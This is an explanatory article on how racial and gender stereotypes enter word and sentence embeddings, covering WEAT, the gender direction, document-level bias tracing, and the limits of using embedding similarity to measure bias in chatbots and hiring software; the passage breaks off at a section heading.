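# Racial and Gender Bias in Word and Sentence Embeddings, and What It Means for Using Them to Detect Bias

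## What embeddings are and how they are used to detect bias

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or a longer text. A computer model trained on a large body of human writing produces the list, and it gives similar lists to texts that people use in similar ways. For example, the numbers for "doctor" are close to those for "physician". Many search engines, chatbots and spam filters use embeddings because a program can compare numbers far more easily than meanings.

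The training text also contains its writers' assumptions about women and men, or about Black and white people, and those assumptions end up in the embeddings. Researchers have spent about a decade documenting the resulting stereotypes. Over the same period, they have used embeddings to look for stereotypes in social media posts, online comments and chatbot output. The embeddings they use to measure bias may therefore be biased themselves.

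### From text to vector

A vector is a list of numbers, and the simplest vectors for text are static word embeddings. A static word embedding is a large table with one row for each word in the vocabulary. Each row usually has a few hundred numbers and stays the same wherever the word appears. Word2vec, which a Google team led by Tomas Mikolov created in 2013, made these tables quick to train. Studies of bias also often use GloVe, from Stanford University. Having only one row per word is a limitation, because "club" gets the same vector whether it means a sandwich, a golf club or a nightclub. A program can represent a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, but this ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical vectors.

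Context-dependent embeddings, which arrived in the late 2010s with models such as ELMo and BERT, give each occurrence of a word its own vector, which depends on the words around it. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how a modern system uses these to produce one vector for a whole text. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, then processes the tokens through a series of layers that update each token's vector with information from the other tokens. This produces one vector per token. The last step, called pooling, reduces these to a single vector, usually by averaging them or by keeping only the vector of a special summary token. The final vector has the same length whether the text is four words or several pages.

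Today's text embedding models follow these steps and are then trained further to compare whole texts. Google's *Embeddings*, a guide for software developers, describes Gemini Embedding 2, a current model that turns up to 8,192 tokens into 3,072 numbers and also accepts images, audio and video. The guide recommends starting the text with a short instruction that names the task, so the same sentence can get one vector for search and another for classification. Baidya points out that what counts as similar depends entirely on what a model's makers trained it to do. A model that puts paraphrases close together may put a question far from its correct answer, because the two use such different words. A similarity score therefore depends on the model as well as the two texts, which people who use embeddings to detect bias are apt to overlook.

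### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the product of the two vectors' first numbers, plus the product of their second numbers, and so on. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The dot product of a and (−4, 3) is zero, so they are at right angles and their similarity is 0. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a and (6, 8) have a similarity of exactly 1 even though one is twice as long as the other. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1.

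The cosine formula doesn't define what counts as a high score. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) ran two very short stories with nearly the same plot through 14 embedding models and got cosines from 0.58 to 0.86. With a cut-off of 0.7, the stories would have counted as alike under ten models and as different under the other four.

### How a classifier uses a vector

A classifier takes the numbers in an embedding as its input features. In the simplest design, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and assigns a label depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the embedding of an online comment is (0.8, −0.3), the weights are 2 and 1, and the constant is −1. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, so a classifier that flags anything above zero flags this comment. Training uses examples that people have already labelled and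 adjusts the weights until the totals match those labels as well as possible. Larger classifiers pass the embedding through more layers first, but they generally end with the same kind of weighted sum.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) built a full-sized admissions model from 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They embedded each applicant's résumé, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts separately with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and kept the first 250 numbers of each embedding, about 1,000 per applicant. They used a linear model to predict an admissions score from those numbers, then simulated admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest scores.

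They left gender out of the data, but the text embeddings still encoded it. They trained another linear model, a diagnostic model called a probe, to predict applicants' self-reported gender from the embeddings, and it reached an AUC of 99.6%. This means that, given one man's file and one woman's, the probe would rank them correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that uses these embeddings can therefore make use of gender even without a gender field.

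### Where embeddings are at work in 2026

Search is the obvious use of embeddings. *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026) lists among the model's users the legal research platform Harvey and Nuuly, a clothing rental company that matches warehouse photographs of untagged garments to its catalogue. Chatbots also use embeddings for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system embeds a question, finds stored passages with nearby vectors, and gives them to the chatbot to use in its answer. Google's guide also lists sentiment analysis, spam detection and duplicate detection. Embeddings suit these bulk sorting tasks because they are cheap. Löber and colleagues note that developers can save storage by cutting Gemini's vectors from 3,072 numbers to 768, and that batch processing halves the price. Once a text is embedded, labelling it can take as little computation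 as one weighted sum.

Some hiring software uses embeddings to screen job applicants. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an encoder (a model that turns text into a vector) and cosine similarity as the core of modern systems for matching candidates to jobs. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) models a version in which a candidate advances if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the résumé and the job description reaches a set threshold. Older software counted shared keywords, so it could miss an applicant who described the right experience in different words. Embeddings help with that, but they also let everything else in the résumé's vector influence the score. Deleting names, pronouns and titles removes only some of the gender information, because other words in a résumé can still reveal gender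 (*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, 2026).

### Three ways to detect bias with embeddings

Social scientists use embeddings to measure associations in a body of text. If they train a word embedding on a set of documents, the distances between words summarise how the words are used in those documents, so they can easily check whether, say, words for careers lie closer to "he" than to "she". Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026) did this in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, using Twitter data from 2018 that covered 51 US regions and 99 countries. They correlated the gender associations in each place's embedding with statistics on gender gaps in education, politics, economics and health, 18 of them international and 5 specific to the United States.

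A quicker variant skips the training and uses an existing encoder. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) applies this variant to stories written by language models. Each sentence's score is its cosine similarity with a male reference vector minus its cosine similarity with a female one, so a positive score means male-stereotypical language. The story's score is that of its most extreme sentence. This seems fragile, because a longer story has more chances to contain an extreme sentence.

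Embeddings also serve as input to classifiers that flag prejudiced or hateful text. Moderators can run such a classifier on users' comments, and researchers use it to test chatbots. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), describes how researchers have a language model complete many prompts, run the completions through a toxicity classifier such as Google's Perspective API, and report, for example, the share that score 0.5 or higher. The classifier's mistakes affect this result. According to the survey, toxicity detectors misclassify tweets in African-American English as negative more often than tweets in Standard American English.

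To check whether a chatbot treats groups differently, a tester can send it two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, embed both answers, and use the cosine similarity of the embeddings to measure how alike the answers are. A low value suggests that changing the group changed the answer. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) defines one version of this measure, Counterfactual Cosine Similarity, as the average over many such pairs.

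Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a semi-automated test on this idea. One pair of prompts concerns how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men. A pair failed if the similarity of the answers fell below 0.9. They tried several similarity measures on a sample of 10,858 pairs, and the choice of measure largely determined how many failed. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, at most 6.3% of pairs failed under cosine similarity between BERT embeddings, but 75% failed under latent semantic analysis, an older technique that builds its vectors from counts of which words occur together. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available models, fewer than 10% of pairs failed with BERT, compared with 93% and 89% with latent semantic analysis.

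Parziale and colleagues adopted latent semantic analysis because it found the most failures. That comparison did not include an independent judgement of which answers were unfair, so a large part of the higher count could be false alarms. They concede that some differences between answers are appropriate, and they leave the final decision to a human tester.

A high similarity score can also mislead. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) reproduces two pieces of career advice from a test for gender bias, one recommending a master's degree in computer science and the other a degree in engineering management. BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token using their embeddings, gave them a similarity score of 0.95. The paper interprets the difference as a hint that women need technical improvement while men should lead. A single pair is weak evidence about any chatbot, but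 it shows that two texts can have very similar embeddings even when they differ in the way a bias test is meant to detect.

### Whose bias the reading reflects

A score that indicates bias may reflect the text under study, the embedding's earlier training, or both, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. For example, the sentence "The nurse finished the night shift" contains nothing about gender, but an encoder pre-trained on web text may still place it nearer to a female reference vector than to a male one because of how other people have written about nurses. A researcher who uses that encoder to score a chatbot's story containing this sentence will record a lean towards women that came from the encoder. Training a new embedding on the documents under study, as in the Twitter study, largely avoids this problem.

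This concern already applies to a published result. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) bases the finding in its title on the cosine similarity between BERT embeddings of ChatGPT's texts about each group. An earlier version, *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024), describes this method, which used 500 completions per prompt. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that studies of this effect have mostly used encoder models, which "may have inadvertently introduced biases". If BERT gives unusually similar vectors to any text that mentions a certain group, the method will make ChatGPT's texts about that group look more homogeneous than they are.

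Names alone can change the similarity score between two texts. In 13 of the 14 models that Manchanda and Shivaswamy tried, a story in which Alejandro feeds an injured bird scored as more similar to one in which Alejandro eats the bird than to one in which Jelani feeds it. The two Alejandro stories also share more of their exact wording, so the name may not explain the whole result. In a larger, better controlled experiment, they made 20 versions of each of a set of film plot summaries by swapping in random names of people and countries, then compared the versions. If the names had made no difference, every cosine similarity would have been 1. The averages ranged from 0.681 to 0.885, depending on the model, and an effect remained when they changed only the names of people. A test that swaps names between prompts therefore has to account for a difference between answers that repeat those names,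 even when the chatbot's advice is word for word the same.

### Regularity, prejudice and where to measure

"Bias" can simply mean a statistical regularity. "Nurse" may be closer to "she" than to "he" just because most nurses are women, and Friedman and colleagues value such associations as evidence about the culture that produced the text. Gallegos and colleagues use "bias" to mean a wrong, namely "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. They class stereotyping, slurs and poorer performance on a group's dialect as representational harms, and discrimination in distributing resources or opportunities, such as jobs, as allocational harms.

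An embedding score detects a regularity in text, such as an association between women and nursing. That association can be useful in a study of the labour market and harmful in a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Calling it harmful therefore requires a further argument about who is harmed and how, which Gallegos and colleagues say research in the field often omits.

Researchers also divide bias measures into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic measure is a score computed from the embedding alone. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close two groups of words lie to two sets of attribute words. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) instead compares how close whole sentences about social groups lie to statements such as "This person is trustworthy" and "This person is unreliable".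 An extrinsic measure is based on the decisions or errors of a system that uses the embedding. One example is a hate-speech detector's false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, for each group of speakers. Gallegos and colleagues note that some researchers use the terms differently, calling bias in a pre-trained model intrinsic and bias that arises when someone adapts the model to a task extrinsic.

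The admissions experiment contains both kinds of evidence. The probe's 99.6% result is intrinsic evidence. It shows that the vectors encode gender, but not who would be admitted. For extrinsic evidence, Isley and colleagues deliberately distorted the scores they used as training labels. At the most extreme setting, they raised men's scores by an average of 2.5 points and lowered women's by the same amount, on a scale from 4 to 20. The model trained on those scores put almost no women in its top 20%. The share of women fell as the distortion of the labels grew, even though the applicants' vectors were the same at every setting.

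## How word embeddings learn racial and gender stereotypes

A word embedding picks up stereotypes by the same process that places "doctor" near "physician". The training program learns only from which words appear near which others in a large body of text (a corpus). GloVe starts by counting how often each word occurs within a few words of every other word. It gives each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour. It then adjusts all the vectors until the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector, plus a constant for each, comes close to the logarithm of the pair's count.

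The table of counts has one column for each word in the vocabulary, but each finished vector has only a few hundred numbers, so the vectors can't reproduce every count. They keep the broad patterns, and words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. Word2vec learns by predicting neighbours instead of counting them, but *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) explains that word2vec implicitly compresses a similar table.

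### Why "nurse" moves towards "woman"

Two words can have similar vectors because they often appear side by side, which researchers call first-order similarity, or because they appear with the same other words, which is second-order similarity. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" have similar vectors for the second reason, since people write about both with the words they use for cities.

Second-order similarity matters for stereotypes because people tend to leave the obvious unsaid. This habit, known as reporting bias, makes simple counts misleading. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting these phrases alone would link nurses more strongly to men and quarterbacks more strongly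 to women. In the embedding, however, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

A small example with invented counts shows how this can happen. Each row gives the number of times a word appears near four other words:

| | her | his | male | female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 40 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| woman | 60 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| man | 15 | 60 | 4 | 2 |

"Nurse" appears four times as often with "male" as with "female". But its whole row is much more like the row for "woman" than the row for "man", because "nurse" and "woman" both appear so often with "her". When the rows are used as vectors, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "woman" and 0.47 with "man". Real embeddings draw on thousands of neighbouring words, so the pronouns, clothes, relatives and hobbies that writers mention around nurses can all contribute to such similarities.

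An embedding can make a stereotype stronger than it was in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia and used ten word pairs, such as "woman" and "man", to measure how far words leaned towards one gender. They compared this with the lean each word would have had if the embedding had reproduced the text's co-occurrence statistics perfectly. Negative numbers mean a female lean. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the embedding, and "housekeeper" from −0.132 to −0.927. "Architect" leaned slightly female in the text, at −0.063, and male in the embedding, at 0.162.

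Across 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average gender lean, ignoring its direction, rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. It rose even more for words that have a gender by definition, such as "queen". For 200 random words from the rest of the vocabulary, it barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to second-order similarity, which pulls "nurse" closer to "woman" than their direct co-occurrence would justify. They had to estimate some constants to put the text and the embedding on one scale, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but a poor estimate would probably have shifted the random words too.

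### Analogies between "he" and "she"

Embeddings became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts the vector for "man", adds the vector for "woman" and finds the word whose vector is nearest to the result, which is "queen". This works because the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that it is also roughly the same as the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They used a popular word2vec embedding that Google had trained on news articles, and remarked that one might have hoped professional journalists' writing would contain little bias.

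To avoid hand-picking examples, they had a program search for pairs of words, x and y, that fit "she is to x as he is to y". The program scored each pair as follows:

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y), if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and otherwise 0

A pair scores highly if the step from y to x points in nearly the same direction as the step from "he" to "she". The limit on the length of the step from y to x keeps out unrelated words. Since all the word vectors have length 1, this limit means that the angle between x and y can be at most 60 degrees.

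Ten American crowd workers judged each of the 150 analogies that the program produced. At least five rated 72 analogies as appropriate to gender, such as queen–king and waitress–waiter. At least five rated 29, or 19%, as stereotypes, including sewing–carpentry, nurse–surgeon and cupcakes–pizzas.

These analogies are weaker evidence than they look. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that standard analogy software never returns a word from the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", it cannot return "doctor", even if that is the closest match. When the researchers removed this restriction, the result was "doctor", and the "computer programmer" analogy likewise gave "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". The search for pairs has a similar restriction, because a pair made of the same word twice scores 0.

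The restriction also raises accuracy on analogies that don't involve stereotypes. Without it, the standard method's accuracy on a well-known set of test questions fell from 74% to 21%, and a typical answer was "man is to king as woman is to king". The unrestricted answer "doctor" therefore mostly shows that adding "woman" and subtracting "man" moves a vector only a short way, and doesn't show that the embedding is free of gender stereotypes.

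Small technical choices also affect which analogies an embedding produces. With the pair-scoring formula, "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." gave "nurse" when Nissim and colleagues limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. They also describe a study of racial bias by Thomas Manzini and colleagues, which reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini's team had accidentally entered the question the wrong way round, and the actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", which they corrected in later versions. Nissim and colleagues don't doubt that embeddings contain human biases, but they think analogies are probably the wrong tool for finding them.

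### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured gender associations without using analogies. Their simplest method was to subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and see how far each occupation lay along the resulting line. "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher" were at the male end. The positions agreed moderately well with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would be perfect agreement). They agreed more closely, at 0.81, with positions in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, so the pattern is not limited to news articles or word2vec.

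The difference between one pair of words, such as "man" and "woman", is an unreliable measure of gender because the words can also differ in how they are used. "Man" can be a verb or an exclamation, and people "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences between ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for as much of the variation in a set of vectors as possible. One direction accounted for most of the variation in these differences, far more than the top direction did for random vectors. They call this the gender direction, g.

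Words gendered by definition are hard to tell apart from words gendered by stereotype along the line between "he" and "she". Crowd workers supplied 100 words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 100 that are gendered only by stereotype, such as "sewing". In the embedding, 92% of the first list and 89% of the second were closer to the expected pronoun, "she" or "he". The line is also an imperfect measure of gender, since even "male" falls on the female side, though not as far as "female" does. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" may be responsible.

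They distinguish two kinds of bias. Direct bias is an association between gender and a word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". For a set N of neutral words, they define it as an average:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over the words w in N

The exponent c sets how strictly the measure treats small associations. With c = 1, the measure is the average absolute cosine between each word and the gender direction. For 327 occupations the result was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues take as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. That seems a little strong for an average of 0.08, since two random directions in 300 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.05. The typical occupation is therefore only modestly more gendered than chance, though words such as "homemaker" are much more so.

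Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that comes from gender. "Receptionist", for example, is much closer to "softball" than to "football", although neither sport has anything to do with answering telephones. To estimate how much of a similarity is due to gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues remove the part of each vector that lies along the gender direction, rescale the vectors to length 1 and compare them again:

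β(w, v) = (similarity before − similarity after) / similarity before

For instance, if a similarity fell from 0.30 to 0.10, β would be 0.20/0.30, or 67%. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a β of 67% for "softball" and "receptionist", 35% for "softball" and "waitress", and −1% for "softball" and "pitcher", which are related through the sport itself. They then proposed a way to remove the gender direction from neutral words, discussed in a later section.

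### The association test

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, compares groups of words, so it depends less on the oddities of any single word. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced it in the preprint *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, and the journal *Science* published a revised version the next year. They modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study associations that people may not report or notice. Participants in that test sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Most people are faster when pleasant words share a key with flowers than when they share one with insects. Psychologists disagree about how well the human test measures bias, and their disagreement also applies to any comparison with it.

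WEAT replaces reaction times with cosine similarities. It needs two equally large sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The first step is to give each target word w a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that the word is closer, on average, to the words in A. The test statistic adds up the scores in X and subtracts those in Y:

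S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

The p-value comes from a permutation test. A program pools the target words, divides them into two equal halves in every possible way (or in a large random sample of ways) and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger S than the real one. The effect size, d, describes how far apart the two groups are:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

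The largest possible d is 2. It occurs when all the words in X have one score and all the words in Y have another, because the standard deviation is then half the difference between the means. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that if X and Y have only one word each, d is always 2 or −2, even when the two scores are almost equal.

This small example uses invented vectors of length 1. The male attribute words are he = (1, 0) and man = (0.8, 0.6), and the female ones are she = (0, 1) and woman = (0.6, 0.8). The targets in X are engineer = (0.96, 0.28) and lawyer = (0.71, 0.71), and those in Y are librarian = (0.35, 0.94) and nurse = (0.28, 0.96).

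The cosines of "engineer" with "he" and "man" are 0.96 and 0.94, averaging 0.95. Its cosines with "she" and "woman" are 0.28 and 0.80, averaging 0.54. Its score is 0.95 − 0.54 = 0.41. The same calculation gives 0 for "lawyer", −0.35 for "librarian" and −0.41 for "nurse". The test statistic is (0.41 + 0) − (−0.35 − 0.41) = 1.17. The mean score is about 0.20 for "engineer" and "lawyer" and −0.38 for "librarian" and "nurse", and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.33, so d is about 1.79.

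That is close to the maximum, but it would not count as statistically significant. Four words can be divided into two pairs in only six ways. None of the other five gives a larger statistic, but a grouping this extreme would still occur by chance one time in six. The example also shows that WEAT is a relative measure. "Lawyer" has no lean, and d is large because the words in Y lean so strongly the other way.

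### What the test found in GloVe

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, ran ten such tests on a ready-made GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, which kept them from choosing words that would give the answer they expected. They did have to drop some African American names that were too rare in the corpus, and they dropped the same number of European American names at random.

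The table compares their results with the human ones. *Replication Replication*, the documentation of a software package for rerunning the tests, reproduces all ten effect sizes and also gives the raw test statistics. The last column shows the gap between the two groups' mean scores, which is each statistic divided by the number of words in one target set.

| Targets and attributes | d in people | d in GloVe | Gap in GloVe |
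|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects; pleasant or unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 0.090 |
| Musical instruments or weapons; pleasant or unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 0.092 |
| European American or African American names; pleasant or unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.051 |
| Names from the résumé study; pleasant or unpleasant, first list | – | 1.50 | 0.045 |
| Names from the résumé study; pleasant or unpleasant, second list | – | 1.28 | 0.057 |
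| Male or female names; career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 0.158 |
| Mathematics or arts; male or female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.025 |
| Science or arts; male or female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 0.043 |
| Mental or physical disease; temporary or permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 0.084 |
| Young or old people's names; pleasant or unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | 0.048 |

All ten associations were in the expected direction and statistically significant. The tests with flowers and musical instruments are a check on the method, since few people object to preferring flowers to insects. By the same calculation, European American names are closer to words such as "love" and "peace" than African American names are. The preprint reports that the tests also found large, statistically significant effects in the word2vec news embedding.

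The résumé names come from an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. The embedding shows that the two groups of names also differ in how strongly they are associated with pleasantness in ordinary web text, which fits with the idea that implicit associations play a part in the hiring gap. But the embedding doesn't measure employers' decisions, so it can't show why the gap occurred.

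Caliskan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the table's effect sizes for GloVe and for people, so 1.81 against 0.72 doesn't show that GloVe links men with careers more than twice as strongly as people do. The subjects in the human test are people, and a small p-value means that the result would probably hold for other people like them. WEAT uses words as its "subjects", so a small p-value there means that the two groups of words differ more than random groupings of the same words would. It doesn't measure how many people share the association, because Caliskan-Islam and colleagues liken the embedding to an average over everyone who wrote the corpus, with no way to observe how those writers differ.

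A large effect size can also come from a small gap, as the last column shows. The effect size for the names is 1.41, but the underlying gap is only about 0.05 on a scale where cosines run from −1 to 1. The effect size is large because the names within each group have similar scores, so even a small gap separates the groups cleanly. Of the two rows for the résumé names, the one with the larger d has the smaller gap. Programs that use embeddings work with the vectors themselves, so d alone is a poor guide to how much an association will affect their output.

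### Stereotypes and statistics

Some of these associations match facts about the world. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations by how much more strongly they were associated with female words than with male words. Each score is s from above, divided by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in American labour statistics for 2015. For first names that both women and men use, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who are women was 0.84.

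An embedding trained only on text thus reflects fairly accurately who does which job. The occupations had to have one-word names, so "chemical engineer" became "engineer". The result may not hold as well for more specialised jobs.

Other associations have no such fact behind them. No employment statistic makes one group's names more pleasant than another's. *Based on Billions of Words on the Internet, People = Men* reports that in a corpus of more than 630 billion words, the concept of a person is more similar to "man" than to "woman". That result came from three studies and three preregistered replications, for which the researchers had published their plans beforehand. Since women and men each make up about half of humanity, the difference presumably reflects whom people write about and whom they have in mind when they write "people".

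### Tracing the bias to particular documents

If the stereotypes come from the text, it should be possible to find the documents responsible. Deleting a document, retraining the embedding and measuring the change in the WEAT effect size would show that document's influence, but doing this for every article in a newspaper archive would take far too long. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) estimate the change for GloVe without retraining. The table of word counts for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so they subtract one document's counts and estimate how the vectors of the WEAT words would shift. To keep the calculation manageable, they assume that the vectors for neighbouring words stay fixed. They then recalculate the effect size from the shifted vectors.

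The researchers tested this method on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, where the test measuring the association of science with men and arts with women gave an effect size of 1.14. To check the method's estimates, they removed sets of documents and retrained the embeddings. The estimated and actual changes were closely correlated across two corpora and two tests, with an r² of at least 0.985, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Removing the documents the method had identified made a significant difference in 38 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 36 when documents were removed at random.

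Most articles had almost no effect, but removing 0.07% of them reversed the association, so that science leaned female. When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the total, the effect size in a word2vec embedding also fell, from 1.35 to 0.11. The embedding's accuracy on ordinary analogies did not change significantly.

Most of the influential articles are unsurprising. Those that strengthened the association included obituaries of male astronomers and engineers, and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. Among those that weakened it was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Even accurate, unprejudiced obituaries of male scientists and reports of whom the academy elected add to the stereotype. Deleting offensive text from a corpus would therefore leave much of the bias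 in place.

Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms of them alongside male or female words. Second-order similarity also explains their influence, which direct word counts miss. In a corpus of Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents chosen by a method based on direct word counts lowered the effect size by 4%, while removing the ten chosen by Brunet and colleagues lowered it by 40%.

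The reversal behind the 0.07% figure comes partly from a weakness in WEAT, which counts rare words as much as common ones. A rare word's vector is learned from few occurrences, so a handful of articles can change it a lot. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or used the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. The figure therefore doesn't show that so few articles contained all the newspaper's sexism. But the weakness doesn't explain the whole reversal, because removing the 10,000 most influential articles also shifted the science and arts words in the expected directions along a gender line like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used.

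### Finding biases without a word list

WEAT can only find the biases that someone thinks to test for. An American researcher might never check for caste prejudice, for instance, and would miss an association with certain Indian surnames. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) designed a program that finds the groups and the associations by itself.

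The program sorts the vectors of a long list of first names into 12 clusters, using no information about the people who have those names. It also sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 clusters, which turn out to be topics such as food, sports and occupations. For each group of names, it then finds the three words in each topic most strongly associated with that group. Because such a search will always find something, the program repeats it 10,000 times, each time after randomly rotating all the name vectors relative to the word vectors. This preserves the patterns among the names and among the words but destroys any real alignment between the two. The program keeps only associations stronger than would be expected from the random rotations, limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

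The clusters of names matched social groups surprisingly well. In the word2vec news embedding, two clusters were 98% female and one was 70% Hispanic. Another consisted of Israeli names, which few people studying American text would have thought to test separately. The words associated with the clusters were often offensive: they included "illegal immigrant", "deported" and "drug trafficking" for the mostly Hispanic cluster, and "aggravated robbery" and "felonious assault" for a mostly male cluster that was 32% Black.

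Swinger and colleagues ran the program on three embeddings and asked crowd workers to match the strongest sets of associations to the groups of names, based on society's stereotypes rather than their own beliefs. The workers chose from an average of about eight groups, so random guessing would have been right about 12% of the time.

| Embedding | Significant associations | Workers' top choice agreed | Rated offensive |
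|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (news) | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText (web) | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe (web) | 442 | 48% | 24% |

GloVe had the most significant associations but the lowest agreement, so the number of significant associations does not measure how many recognisable stereotypes an embedding contains. Some associations may be stereotypes that the workers didn't know, and others may reflect facts about naming or quirks of the corpus. The workers were also not a cross-section of the public, because they had passed a test of their familiarity with the names that only 37% of candidates passed.

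The program also found many more cases like "softball" and "receptionist". In the news embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". If a hiring program used this embedding, a sport on an applicant's résumé could affect which jobs they seemed to suit. Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 combinations of significant associations in that embedding and found that 99% had the potential for this kind of indirect bias.

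Swinger and colleagues suggest that if the program finds no biases, this is evidence that there are none. That evidence can only be weak, because the program uses names to identify groups. For example, no cluster of first names corresponded to Asian Americans, even when the researchers allowed more clusters. A largely Asian cluster appeared only when they used surnames instead. The method can also miss biases against any group whose names are similar to everyone else's, and the researchers say it is unclear how well it can capture bias against non-binary people.

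## Racial and gender bias in sentence embeddings

Search engines and classifiers that use a text embedding model represent each text as a single vector. A bias in the vector for "nurse" therefore affects them only if it carries over to the vectors for sentences about nurses, and it may not. The other words in a sentence can strengthen or weaken an association, and an encoder's extra training on pairs of texts, such as questions and their answers, can move the vectors for texts about different social groups closer together or further apart.

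### The association test with sentences

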